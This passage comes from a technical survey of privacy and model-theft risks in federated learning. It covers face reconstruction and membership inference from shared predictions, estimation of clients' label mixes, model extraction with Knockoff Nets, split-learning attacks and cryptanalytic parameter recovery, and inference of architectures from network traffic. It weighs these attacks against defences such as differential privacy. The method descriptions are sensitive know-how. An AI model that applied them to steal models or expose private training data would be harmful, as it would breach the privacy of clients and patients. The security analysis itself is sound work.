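| FaceScrub | Clear | Blurred | 74.5% | 62.5% | 20.0% | 95.0% |
| LAG | Adult | Young | 63.5% | 15.0% | 26.5% | 98.5% |
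| LFW | Unmasked | Masked | 79.0% | 15.5% | 71.5% | 85.5% |

An earlier inversion attack that didn't use pairs succeeded for at most 10% of people in FedMD. Takahashi and colleagues think FedGEMS leaks less because its clients keep training on labelled public data, which dilutes the effect of the private data.

Gradient inversion did better on every dataset, and it needed no public photographs. However, that attacker had the architecture, parameters and gradients, and knew how many people were in each client's data. The comparison therefore suggests that predictions leak less than gradients, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from knowing the architecture.

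There is also a theoretical reason to expect gradients to leak more than predictions. If a network ends in a dense layer with biases, dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients recovers its inputs. The network's predictions depend on the image only through those inputs, so they can't contain more information about the image than the gradients do.

The success rates probably exaggerate how much the predictions reveal, because the server starts with a lot of information about the people it is attacking. Takahashi and colleagues used image-editing networks to remove the masks, age the young faces and sharpen the blurred ones, then steered the attack slightly towards the edited images. On LFW, the edited public photographs had an SSIM of 0.92 with the private ones, compared with 0.48 for the rebuilt faces. The edited photographs were also closer on the other two datasets. Editing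 the public photographs and ignoring the client's predictions might therefore produce a better likeness than the attack does.

The predictions do seem to contribute to the attack, though. Without the edited photographs, the attack on FedMD still succeeded for 65.5% to 76.5% of people. Takahashi and colleagues also note that editing can miss features hidden by a mask, such as a beard.

A reconstructed face can also count as a success without looking much like the person. In FedMD on FaceScrub, changing one setting raised the success rate from 38.5% to 87.5% but lowered the average SSIM from 0.90 to 0.45. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack produces a representative face for each person, not an exact copy of any photograph.

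The attack is most worrying when the public dataset covers the same people or classes as the private one. If hospitals used public X-rays of strangers, the server would have nothing like a masked photograph of each patient. Their models would also classify diseases rather than people, so a similar attack might produce a typical pneumonia X-ray, which would reveal little about any one patient.

### Averaging predictions to find the mix of labels

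A simpler attack estimates how common each class is in a client's training data. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) do this in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* by using a model's tendency to favour the classes it saw most often. They trained a model on data with many cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of horses. On average, it gave "horse" a probability of 57%, "cat" 22% and "truck" 7%.

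The server chooses public examples with equal numbers from each class, converts the client's logits for them to probabilities, and averages the results:

estimated share of class m = average probability of class m over the public examples

Suppose half the public X-rays show pneumonia and half are healthy. A hospital's model gives pneumonia an average probability of 90% on the X-rays that show it and 40% on the healthy ones. The overall average is 65%, so the server estimates that 65% of the hospital's training X-rays show pneumonia.

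Shi and colleagues tested this with ten clients on FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus, which combines the clients' predictions in a way that limits the influence of outliers. When CIFAR-10's classes were very unevenly divided among clients, the estimates for DS-FL were wrong by an average of 3 percentage points per class, compared with 15 for random guesses. When the classes were nearly even, the average error was 1 point, compared with 5. Random guessing is a weak comparison in the second case, because an attacker could guess that all classes were equally common.

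The attack also worked when the public images came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. It was least accurate for FedMD on very uneven shopping data, where the largest error for any class averaged 32 points. FedMD's clients train on labelled public data first, which makes their models depend less on their private data.

A mix of labels doesn't identify anyone, but it can be commercially sensitive, for example by showing a competitor which diseases a hospital treats.

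### Using other clients as shadow models

FD-Leaks is an earlier membership attack on prediction sharing in which a malicious client uses its own model as the shadow model. *GradDiff* (Wang, Wu and Guan, 2024) describes another, which compares gradients and has an active version that alters the target model. Shi and colleagues argue that these attacks work poorly when clients have different kinds of data, because the attacker needs a shadow model trained on data like the target's.

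Shi and colleagues adapted LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, to get round this problem in two ways. Both versions compare the target client's confidence on a suspect record with the confidence of models that weren't trained on it. To get the client's prediction, the server adds the suspect record to the public dataset. A client might well object if it knew why the record was there, but Shi and colleagues still call the server honest-but-curious because these protocols let it choose the public data.

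The first version, Co-op LiRA, uses the other clients' models for comparison, so the server doesn't have to train its own. The server first estimates every client's mix of labels and keeps only the clients whose mix is similar to the target's. Suppose nine other hospitals have an average LiRA score of 2 on a patient's scan, with a standard deviation of 1, and the target hospital scores 4.5. A hospital that hadn't trained on the scan would score that high only about 0.6% of the time, so the scan was probably in the target's training data. This assumes that the other hospitals didn't train on the same scan.

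Distillation-based LiRA is for clients whose data are unlike anyone else's. The server trains 32 student models to imitate the target's predictions on random parts of the public data, leaving out the suspect records. The students should behave much like the target on records that neither has seen, but the target is often more confident than its students on records it trained on.

The attack depends on the students not learning too much of what the target memorised. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* reports that students trained on a teacher's probabilities can correctly answer some memorised examples they never saw. This is another way predictions can leak private information, but it would also make the attack harder, because the students would behave more like the target on its training records.

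The table shows the share of training images identified on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, after the first round of local training.

| Attack | Division of classes among clients | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-op LiRA | Nearly even | 6.7% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Distillation-based LiRA | Nearly even | 10.4% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| Distillation-based LiRA | Uneven | 8.1% | 11.3% | 5.8% |
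| Distillation-based LiRA | Very uneven | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.1% |

The clients had an average of about 4,000 training images each, so a rate of 19.4% means nearly 800 images. Neither attack identified more than 2% of members in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, or in the shopping data.

Uneven data make membership harder to detect because a model trained mostly on cats gives confident predictions for nearly every cat, including those not in its training data. The label attack reveals this same imbalance. A specialist hospital might therefore protect its individual patients better than a general one, but reveal more about which conditions it treats.

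Distillation-based LiRA became less effective over the first few rounds and then levelled off, while Co-op LiRA stayed about as effective throughout. Longer local training made clients more vulnerable. In one test on DS-FL, going from two to six passes through the private data per round raised the share of members identified from 8.1% to 15.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### The attackers' models had the right architecture

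Takahashi and colleagues and Shi and colleagues assume that the server doesn't know the clients' architectures, but in their experiments the attacker's models had the same architecture as the client's. In the face tests, the server and clients all used the same small network. Shi and colleagues gave the student models the target's architecture, and the models for Co-op LiRA also had that architecture because all ten clients used the same design.

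Shi and colleagues justify this by citing the original LiRA paper and writing that their method isn't affected by differences between clients' architectures. But Carlini and colleagues found in that paper that LiRA works best when the attacker's shadow models have the same architecture as the target model.

This matters most for Co-op LiRA, because clients often choose to share predictions so that they can use different model designs. If one hospital's network is much larger than those of the other nine, it may be more confident about a scan whether or not it was trained on that scan.

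The label attack gives the clearest evidence that hiding architectures and parameters doesn't prevent leakage. The server only averages predictions, so the same calculation works for any architecture. The face and membership attacks also worked without the client's parameters, but these experiments don't show how much the matching architecture helped.

One study of prediction sharing did vary the client's architecture, but its attacker was trying to copy the model. In *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker used a two-layer network to imitate six clients' models, including the eight-layer AlexNet. Each copy's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's.

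### Defences and what they cost

Takahashi and colleagues didn't test any defences. Shi and colleagues had clients train with differential privacy, then ran Co-op LiRA against DS-FL on CIFAR-10, with the classes nearly even. The table gives the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Noise level | ε | Average accuracy of clients' models | Members identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
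| None | No limit | 59.1% | 15.8% |
| 0.1 | Over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | Over 5,000 | 41.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | Over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.3% | 1.3% |

The smallest amount of noise blocked most of this attack, even though an ε above 10,000 guarantees nothing. But it also lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, and a meaningful guarantee would require far more noise than any tested here, which would make the model close to useless. The noise protected the mix of labels less well, because differential privacy for individual records isn't meant to hide how common each class is. Even at the highest noise level, the server's estimates of the mix were much better than random guesses.

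Reducing overfitting might protect clients with less loss of accuracy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA loses much of its advantage when the model's owner uses standard methods against overfitting or starts from a model already trained on other data, with no loss of accuracy. The clients in Shi and colleagues' tests probably overfitted a lot, since they reached only 54.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training alone with nearly even classes.

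A client could also refuse to give predictions for public records that are in its own training data. Shi and colleagues could still identify some of these records, either by training a copy of the client's model on its other answers and querying the copy, or by asking the client about slightly altered versions of the record. These methods identified 4.5% and 4.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 20% to 22% when clients answered everything. Refusing therefore reduces leakage, but a client that refuses only for its own training records reveals which records those are, so it would have to withhold some other answers too.

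All these attacks use the predictions of individual clients, so they would be harder if encryption let the server see only the average. Takahashi and colleagues suggest encryption as future work. CaPC already hides individual votes, but this takes a lot of computing time.

Wan and colleagues compared several defences against a server that tries to copy a client's model. The clients classified photographs of house numbers, and the server trained its copy on their predictions.

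| Defence | Accuracy of client's model | Accuracy of server's copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Unrelated public images | 53.6% | 53.8% |
| Sharing predictions only once | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| Gaussian noise on the logits | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Laplace noise on the logits | 65.2% | 67.6% |

The server's copy was about as good as the client's model in every case. The defences made the copy less accurate mostly by making the client's model less accurate too, because clients learn from the same predictions the server uses to copy their models.

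Wan and colleagues propose a more selective defence called FedLP. The client draws a random number and tries adding it to each class's score in turn. It estimates how much each change would disrupt the training of a copy, then sends the version that would disrupt it most. In a test with handwritten characters, FedLP reduced the client's accuracy by about 8 percentage points less than ordinary noise did for the same protection. But with the house numbers, limiting the copy to about 61% accuracy reduced the client's accuracy from 71.1% to about 59%, so the server's copy was still slightly better than the client's model.

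## Whether knowing the architecture makes a model easier to steal

A thief can take a model's design, copy its behaviour or recover its exact parameters. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes stealing a design from stealing what a model can do, because a rival with the design can build and improve its own models. Keeping the architecture secret protects the design unless someone works it out, but it protects the behaviour and parameters only if the thief needs the design to get them.

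A client in ordinary federated averaging already has the whole model, so it doesn't need to extract anything. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, point out that a free-rider can join, download the latest model and keep it. Extraction matters when the protocol withholds something, such as the private model behind a proxy or the server's layers in split learning.

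### Copying behaviour

Most research on model theft is about copying a model's behaviour. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) counts 97 papers that introduce methods for doing this, almost half of them for image classifiers. The attacker usually sends unlabelled inputs, such as photographs from the web, to the target model and trains a surrogate on its outputs, which may be probabilities for every class or just the top label.

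Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, distinguish two ways to score the surrogate. Accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target, including when both are wrong. Suppose a hospital's model misclassifies 10 of 100 X-rays, and the surrogate misclassifies a different 10. Both are 90% accurate, but they agree on only 80 X-rays, so the surrogate's fidelity is 80%.

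A rival that wants to offer the same service mainly needs an accurate surrogate, while an attacker who wants to use the surrogate to find inputs that fool the target needs one with high fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues found that surrogates reproduce a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so accurate models are easier to copy faithfully.

### Knockoff Nets with the wrong architecture

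Knockoff Nets, a well-known attack from 2019, lets an attacker copy an image classifier without knowing its architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) re-examined it in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. Their attacker sent each target 100,000 ImageNet photographs and used the outputs to fine-tune a ResNet-34 already trained on ImageNet.

When the targets and copies were both fine-tuned ResNet-34s, the copies did well on most tasks. A classifier of 256 kinds of object was 74.6% accurate, and its copy was 72.2% accurate. For bird species, the figures were 77.2% and 70.9%. The attack worked worst on retina scans, where the target reached 71.1% and the copy 53.5%.

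They then varied the architectures. The table gives accuracy.

| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG16 copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs, fine-tuned ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, five-layer network | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, nine-layer network | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

The attacker's copy of a ResNet-34 was about five percentage points worse when it used VGG16 instead of the right architecture. The copies of the two small networks were much worse, and Atli and colleagues list mismatched architectures among the conditions that weaken the attack. But the owner had also trained the small networks from scratch, while the attacker started from a pre-trained model. Nobody tried to copy the five-layer network with another five-layer network, so the experiment doesn't show that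 knowing the design would have helped.

Restricting the target model's answers sometimes affected the copy's accuracy far more than the architecture did. In a separate test where the target gave only its top label, the accuracy of the copied bird classifier fell from 54.8% to 18.0%, while that of a copied classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign fell only from 92.4% to 91.6%.

### Bigger surrogates and the right image size

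An attacker who can run a program on the same processor as a target model may be able to infer the model's architecture and the size of the images it takes. In *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024) ran the Knockoff Nets attack with and without the correct values to see how much each one helped in stealing the model.

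The table shows the copy's accuracy as a percentage of the target's, after 20,000 queries. All the models took images of the same size.

| Target | Task | VGG16 copy | VGG19 copy | ResNet-50 copy | ResNet-101 copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | Indoor scenes | 88% | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| VGG16 | Objects | 94% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| VGG19 | Indoor scenes | 83% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| VGG19 | Objects | 86% | 93% | 92% | 94% |

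An attacker who always used ResNet-101 would have done at least as well as one who knew the architecture. Using the target's own architecture can even be a bad choice. Against a narrow Wide ResNet, a copy with the same architecture reached 43% of the target's accuracy, while a copy ten times as wide reached 57%.

Image size made a much bigger difference. For a bird classifier that took images 128 pixels wide, copies built for the same size reached 91% of its accuracy after 60,000 queries. Copies built for 224 pixels reached 87%, but those built for 32 pixels reached only 15%. Overestimating the size can also hurt, as a 224-pixel copy of a 32-pixel classifier reached only 15% too. This may partly explain why Atli and colleagues got poor copies of the small networks they attacked, which apparently took 32-pixel images while the copies took 224-pixel ones.

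A client that wants to make its model harder to copy might therefore gain more from hiding how it resizes images than from hiding its layers. But the attacker can try several sizes and architectures on the same set of answers, holding some back from training to see which surrogate predicts them best. Correcting a wrong first guess then takes more computing time but no further queries.

### Newer experiments

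More recent studies mostly find that the exact architecture matters little. *DeepTracer* (2025) reports a Knockoff Nets attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with CIFAR-10 images as queries. The copy with the target's architecture was 83.5% accurate, and copies with other architectures were 81.2% to 83.3% accurate. The owner's watermark also survived less well in copies with many more layers, so a thief might prefer a different architecture.

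Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and concluded that knowledge of the target's architecture isn't crucial. Their table lists 34 papers that tried a surrogate with a different architecture, but only 13 of those also tried one with the same architecture as the target. The other 21 show that copying can work without the target's architecture, but not whether using it would make a difference. Based on their own experiments, they advise matching the surrogate to the complexity of the data rather than that of the target.

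Pre-training the surrogate may now matter more than matching the target's architecture. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) used 5,000 label-only queries to attack a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A surrogate from the same family, ResNet-34, matched the target's predictions on 64.5% of test images. A vision transformer pre-trained as part of CLIP, a large model of images and text, matched them on 77.1%.

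Knowing the target could still help when a company has built its classifier by adding a new last layer to a public model and leaving the rest unchanged, as companies often do. A thief who knows which public model the company used already has nearly all the parameters and needs to copy only the last layer. Raj and Varma used a large transformer, ViT-L/16, to copy classifiers of indoor scenes built in this way. Fidelity was 60.5% when the target was also built on ViT-L/16, but 46.8% when it was built on the smaller ViT-B/16. The target built on ViT-L/16 was also more accurate (87.4% against 82.8%), which may account for some of the gap. On CIFAR-10, the gap in fidelity was smaller (94.3% against 91.1%).

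### Stealing the server's layers in split learning

Li and colleagues studied split federated learning, in which many clients train copies of a model's first layers in parallel and a server averages the copies. The server keeps the remaining layers, so a malicious client who wants the whole model has to copy them. The server returns only gradients to clients, not predictions.

Their main target was VGG-11, an 11-layer network that was 91.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. They tried five attacks, all of which start from the client's own layers:

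- **Crafted inputs.** The attacker uses the gradients to turn random inputs into ones the server classifies with low error, then trains a surrogate on them.
- **Generated inputs.** The attacker trains a second network to produce such inputs.
- **Gradient matching.** The attacker trains the surrogate to return the same gradients as the server.
- **Training data.** The attacker ignores the gradients and trains the surrogate on some of the original training records.
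- **Training data with soft labels.** The attacker also uses gradients to estimate how similar the classes look to the server.

They then gave the surrogate the wrong architecture, with one fully connected layer too many or too few, or with twice or half as many channels. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy when the server held five layers and answered up to 10,000 gradient queries.

| Attack | Right architecture | Extra layer | Missing layer | Twice as wide | Half as wide |
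| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crafted inputs | 76.7% | 75.1% | 77.9% | 79.0% | 74.9% |
| Generated inputs | 80.6% | 76.0% | 76.7% | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| Gradient matching | 65.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| Training data | 90.8% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Training data, soft labels | 90.6% | 90.4% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 90.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the architecture makes no great difference to most attacks, though generated inputs lost up to 15 points. Gradient matching failed with every wrong architecture, since guessing would score 10%. The surrogate has to minimise

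‖∇L(S(C(x)), y) − ∇L(V(C(x)), y)‖²

where C is the client's layers, V the server's, S the surrogate and L the loss for label y. Each gradient is with respect to the input x. Two networks can give similar answers while reacting quite differently to small changes in the input, which may be why a surrogate of a different design finds it so hard to match the gradients.

Hiding the server's architecture would have done little to protect the model in this test, because gradient matching was the weakest attack even with the right architecture. An attacker without training data could have used crafted inputs instead. Secrecy might matter more for other networks. When the target was a MobileNetV2, with five layers on the server and 100,000 queries, gradient matching produced a copy that was 91.9% accurate, compared with 61.1% for crafted inputs and 57.6% for generated ones. Li and colleagues didn't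 repeat that attack with the wrong architecture. If it failed there too, an attacker without training data would lose about 30 points of accuracy because of secrecy.

Gradient matching also needs the server's parameters to barely change, as in fine-tuning. When the clients trained VGG-11 from scratch with five layers on the server, gradient matching reached only 12.1% accuracy, even with the right architecture.

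Keeping more layers on the server protected the model better. With eight layers there, the training-data attack reached only 70.3% in the fine-tuning test. But the clients then run fewer layers, so the server can rebuild their images more easily.

### Recovering exact parameters

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats a network like a cipher whose key is its parameters. The paper's attack works on networks that use ReLU. The output of such a network changes linearly with the input, except where a unit's weighted sum crosses zero and the unit switches on or off. The output bends at that point, and the attack uses the bend to recover the unit's weights.

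Suppose one hidden unit computes ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6), and the network multiplies the result by 5 and adds it to the output f. At the input (1, 1), the weighted sum is exactly zero. The attacker takes a small step in each direction and computes

f(x + step) + f(x − step) − 2f(x)

A step of 0.1 in x₁ gives 5 × 0.2 = 1, and a step of 0.1 in x₂ gives 5 × 0.4 = 2. The other units cancel out because their changes on the two sides are equal and opposite. The attacker now knows that the second weight is twice the size of the first, but has to work out the signs separately. If the weights are 1 and 2, the bias must be −3 for the sum to be zero at (1, 1). The true weights and bias are twice as large, but doubling the next weight from 5 to 10 gives exactly the same output.

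After finding every unit in the first layer, the attacker can calculate what that layer does to any input and repeat the process on the second. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and their sizes, and so can tell when every unit in a layer has been found. Without those numbers, sorting the bends by layer would be harder, because units in every layer cause them. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating the Deep* that an attacker can mistake units in deeper layers for units in the layer under attack.

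Carlini and colleagues thought later work could probably drop the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did so for small convolutional networks by working out the architecture during the attack.

The attack is very precise but works only on small networks. Carlini and colleagues used roughly 3 million queries to recover a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. A ResNet-18 has over 100 times as many parameters. Deep networks are also hard to attack. Until recently, attacks that used only the network's outputs rarely got past the third layer. *Navigating the Deep* describes recovering almost all the weights in networks with eight hidden layers, but each layer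 had only eight units.

These attacks also assume that the attacker can send any input and see the network's raw output to many decimal places. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) needed only the top label, though they still assumed that the attacker knows the architecture. They copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs.

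Exact extraction is not much of a threat to the protocols that hide architectures. In FedMD, 3 million queries would take about 600 rounds at 5,000 images each, and the client's model changes in every round. The server would also have to replace the public images with specially calculated inputs, which clients might notice.

### Prediction sharing hands over the answers

Copying a model's behaviour fits prediction sharing much better. After each round of FedMD, the server has the same kind of input and answer pairs that a thief using Knockoff Nets would collect. One round provides as many pairs as Raj and Varma used in their whole attack, and includes scores for every class, whereas they had only labels.

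The public images also tend to resemble the private ones, because the clients choose them for the task. Atli and colleagues built a detector that recognised up to 99% of the attack's queries by how much they differed from the target's usual inputs. They concede that it wouldn't work against an attacker with suitable data. In prediction sharing, the queries aren't suspicious, because the client has agreed to answer them.

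Hiding the architecture doesn't prevent a model from being copied, as Wan and colleagues showed by making an accurate two-layer copy of an eight-layer network. Other clients usually learn less about the model because they see only the averaged scores. In ProxyFL, whoever receives a proxy gets some of the private model's behaviour. These protocols are designed to pass on what a model has learned, and they can do so without revealing any of its layers.

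### What a hidden design is still worth

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons why a good model is expensive to reproduce: collecting the training data, trying out many configurations, and running the final training. A thief who copies a model's behaviour avoids most of the cost of collecting data, because the target model labels it, and can avoid much of the cost of trying configurations by fine-tuning a large public model. Keeping the architecture secret doesn't make either method much harder.

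A copy may still be worth less than the original. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) compared many surrogates of the same target, using tabular data, medical images and text. Surrogates with similar fidelity could differ considerably in other ways, including how fairly they treated different groups of people. A rival's copy of a diagnostic model might therefore match it on most patients but do worse for some groups. Knowing the architecture probably wouldn't prevent this, because the target's answers don't fully determine the copy.

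A secret architecture keeps its value after someone copies the model's behaviour if it has advantages the copy lacks. It may run faster, use less memory or learn from fewer examples, and its owner can retrain it for new tasks. For example, a company whose network is small enough to run inside a portable scanner keeps that advantage even if a rival's much larger copy makes the same diagnoses.

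## Whether a hidden architecture can be worked out from outside

Keeping an architecture secret protects its owner only as long as others cannot infer it. The length and timing of a client's messages, the model's outputs and the contents of an update all depend on the architecture, so each could reveal part of it. The amount revealed depends on the protocol and is usually far less than the full architecture.

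### Counting parameters

In federated averaging, an update contains one number per parameter, so its length gives the total. Suppose an attacker knows that a model sorts 28 by 28 images into ten digits, and guesses that it has one hidden layer of h units. That layer has 784h weights and h biases, and the output layer has 10h weights and 10 biases. The total is

784h + h + 10h + 10 = 795h + 10

If the update contains 101,770 numbers, then h = 101,760 / 795 = 128.

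An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection can't count the parameters in an update, but can see roughly how many bytes are sent. *FLARE*, the paper on wireless traffic, assumes four bytes per parameter, which would make this update about 407,000 bytes. Even an estimate that could be off by 1% would narrow h to 127, 128 or 129.

All this depends on the guess that there is one hidden layer. Other designs have exactly the same total:

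| Units in each hidden layer | Biases | Parameters in each layer, including the output layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | Yes | 100,480 + 1,290 |
| 64, 144, 272 | Yes | 50,240 + 9,360 + 39,440 + 2,730 |
| 103, 186 | No | 80,752 + 19,158 + 1,860 |

The first is the most likely, because engineers tend to choose round numbers such as 128. The total number of parameters can also rule out some designs. For example, no network with two hidden layers and a bias for every unit has exactly 101,770 parameters.

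A server that receives the layers as separate arrays learns much more. If the arrays contain 100,352, 128, 1,280 and 10 numbers, the model almost certainly has the first design. Hatamizadeh and colleagues conceded this weakness in their proposal to send the server bare arrays.

In most protocols that let clients hide their architectures, counting the values in a client's message doesn't reveal the architecture. The length of a FedMD message depends on the number of public images and classes. In ProxyFL, clients send a proxy model whose design everyone already knows, and in HAFL-GHN every client sends a hypernetwork of the same size.

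### Watching the traffic

An eavesdropper can also use timing to learn about the architecture. In federated averaging, the delay between a client downloading the model and uploading its update depends partly on how much computation the architecture requires.

In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tested whether network traffic patterns distinguish convolutional networks from recurrent ones. They ran the server and clients on a single computer and recorded the packets' sizes, directions and timing. They trained three classifiers on 16 recordings and tested them on 23 others. One classifier got all 23 right, and the other two made one mistake each.

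With so few recordings, a classifier with a true accuracy of about 88% could still get a perfect score. The convolutional networks all learned to classify images, while the recurrent ones all learned to forecast sunspots, so the classifiers may have partly recognised the task rather than the architecture. Shuvo and Hossain think the small dataset probably led to overfitting.

*FLARE* used a more realistic setup, in which three different devices trained over Wi-Fi and the attacker watched from the access point for about five minutes at a time. The models included convolutional networks such as ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, and several standard types of recurrent network. When the attacker had trained on the same kinds of model, the paper reports F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 99% for convolutional networks and 98% for recurrent ones.

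When the test included architectures the attacker hadn't trained on, the scores fell to about 91% and 88%. The attacker still found all the convolutional traffic, but about 15% of what it labelled convolutional was something else. The attack also relied on each client keeping the same hardware address and training only one model at a time.

An outsider can't see individual packets in a 5G network, but the base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling records that show when each device may send or receive and how much. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) picked up these records with a software radio on a test network with three clients. From five minutes of records, they distinguished three architecture families, with F1 scores of 97.8% for recurrent networks, 91.8% for transformers and 89.5% for convolutional networks.

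Their classifier rejected only 11.1% of traffic from outside those families and assigned the rest to one of the three. Most traffic on a real network has nothing to do with federated learning, so an eavesdropper would first need to know which devices were training a model.

### From a family to a full design

Knowing whether a network is convolutional or recurrent reveals little of its architecture. Distinguishing between two families gives an attacker at most one bit of information, and distinguishing among three gives at most about 1.6 bits, while identifying one of 1,000 designs takes about 10. The attacker may already have much of that first bit, since someone who knows that a hospital trains on X-rays is unlikely to guess a recurrent network.

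In *FLARE*, traffic patterns were much harder to tell apart for architectures from the same family, such as ResNet and DenseNet. Two versions of ResNet-18 that differ mainly in the order of their operations would probably be even harder to distinguish.

Knowing a client's architecture family did help an attacker slow down training. When the *FLARE* attacker cut a convolutional client's bandwidth by two-thirds, training took 109% longer. An attacker who mistook the client for a recurrent one, and so limited its bandwidth by the wrong amount, delayed training by only 0.1%. In *FLINT*, jamming a convolutional client's signal lengthened the average round from 44 to 243 seconds, though a jammer could presumably do that without knowing the architecture. Neither paper tested whether knowing the family makes it easier to reconstruct training data or tell which records were in it.

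Messages in FedMD all have the same length, but their timing might still reveal something about a client's private model. A client with a large model would take longer to train between messages than one with a small model on the same hardware. However, a slow processor or a bigger dataset would also lengthen the delay, and none of the three traffic studies tested prediction sharing.

### Inferring the design from a model's answers

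An attacker who can query a finished model may be able to infer its design from the answers. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) describes an early method, in which the attacker trains many models with known designs, records their answers to a set of queries, and trains another model to predict design attributes from such answers. The paper reports that knowing the inferred attributes made the target more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

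Early methods of this kind assumed that the attacker had the target's training data, which clients in collaborative learning keep private. *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that works without that data. But a predictor can only choose among the attributes its designer included, so it can't identify a new kind of layer that a company has invented.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, published by Liu and colleagues in September 2026, presents a method that recovers the architecture of small convolutional networks exactly. It builds on the cryptanalytic attack that recovers a unit's weights from a bend in the network's output. The positions of the non-zero weights reveal the architecture.

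A unit in a fully connected layer has a weight for every pixel, while a unit in a convolutional layer looks only at a small square. Suppose the input is a 32 by 32 image and the attacker recovers a list of 1,024 weights for one unit. If all but nine are zero, and those nine form a 3 by 3 square, the layer is convolutional and its filters are 3 by 3. The attacker then reads off the other settings:

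- **Stride.** This is how far the filter moves between positions. If the squares for different units start in columns 4, 6 and 10, the smallest gap is 2, so the stride is 2.
- **Padding.** If some squares are cut off at the edge of the image, the layer adds zeros around it.
- **Channels.** Units in the same channel have the same weights in different places, so the number of distinct patterns gives the number of channels.
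- **Max-pooling.** The output also bends where two values in a pooling window tie for largest. The weights recovered there combine two overlapping squares. If the squares are at most 4 pixels apart and the stride is 2, the window is 4 / 2 + 1 = 3 values wide.

Average pooling has no such ties, but it leaves repeated blocks of equal values in the weights recovered for the next layer.

Liu and colleagues recovered every tested architecture exactly, both from raw outputs and from top labels alone. Most of the work of recovering an architecture overlaps with recovering the parameters. For one network with two convolutional layers, the whole attack on raw outputs took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. Recovering the architecture took only about 210,000 of those queries and 17 seconds.

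The method requires that the attacker can submit any input, including ones that aren't real images, and that the model computes with 64-bit precision and uses ReLU as its only activation function. It also assumes a simple chain of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, which excludes networks with connections that skip layers, such as ResNets.

The networks were tiny. The most varied one had roughly 800 parameters, compared with millions in a ResNet-18. It had three convolutional layers, with one, two and three channels, and a fully connected layer of 18 units. It classified 89.3% of handwritten digits correctly, which is poor for that task.

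Even for a network this small, 210,000 queries would take 42 rounds of FedMD, and the client's model would keep changing. A finished model that a hospital offers to outside users would be more exposed because it stays the same, but few such services compute with 64-bit precision.

### What a table of logits reveals

Prediction sharing can reveal one number about the architecture without any special queries, namely the width of the final layer's input. Suppose this layer receives d numbers and produces logits for c classes. For image i, the logits are

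zᵢ = W · rᵢ + b

Here rᵢ is the list of d numbers, W is a table of weights with c rows and d columns, and b is the list of biases. For n images, put the lists of logits side by side to form a table Z with c rows and n columns:

Z = W · R + b · (1, 1, …, 1)

The rank of a table is the smallest number of its columns that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. Every column of W · R is a combination of the d columns of W, so the rank of W · R is at most d. The bias term repeats a single column, so it adds at most 1, and the rank of Z is at most d + 1.

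For example, a final layer with a single input r (d = 1) and three classes might have weights W = (1, 2, 3) and biases (0, 1, 0). If r is 1, 2 and 4 for three images, the logits are (1, 3, 3), (2, 5, 6) and (4, 9, 12). Subtracting the first list from the other two removes the biases and leaves (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9). The second difference is three times the first, so the server can tell that d is 1 without seeing W or r.

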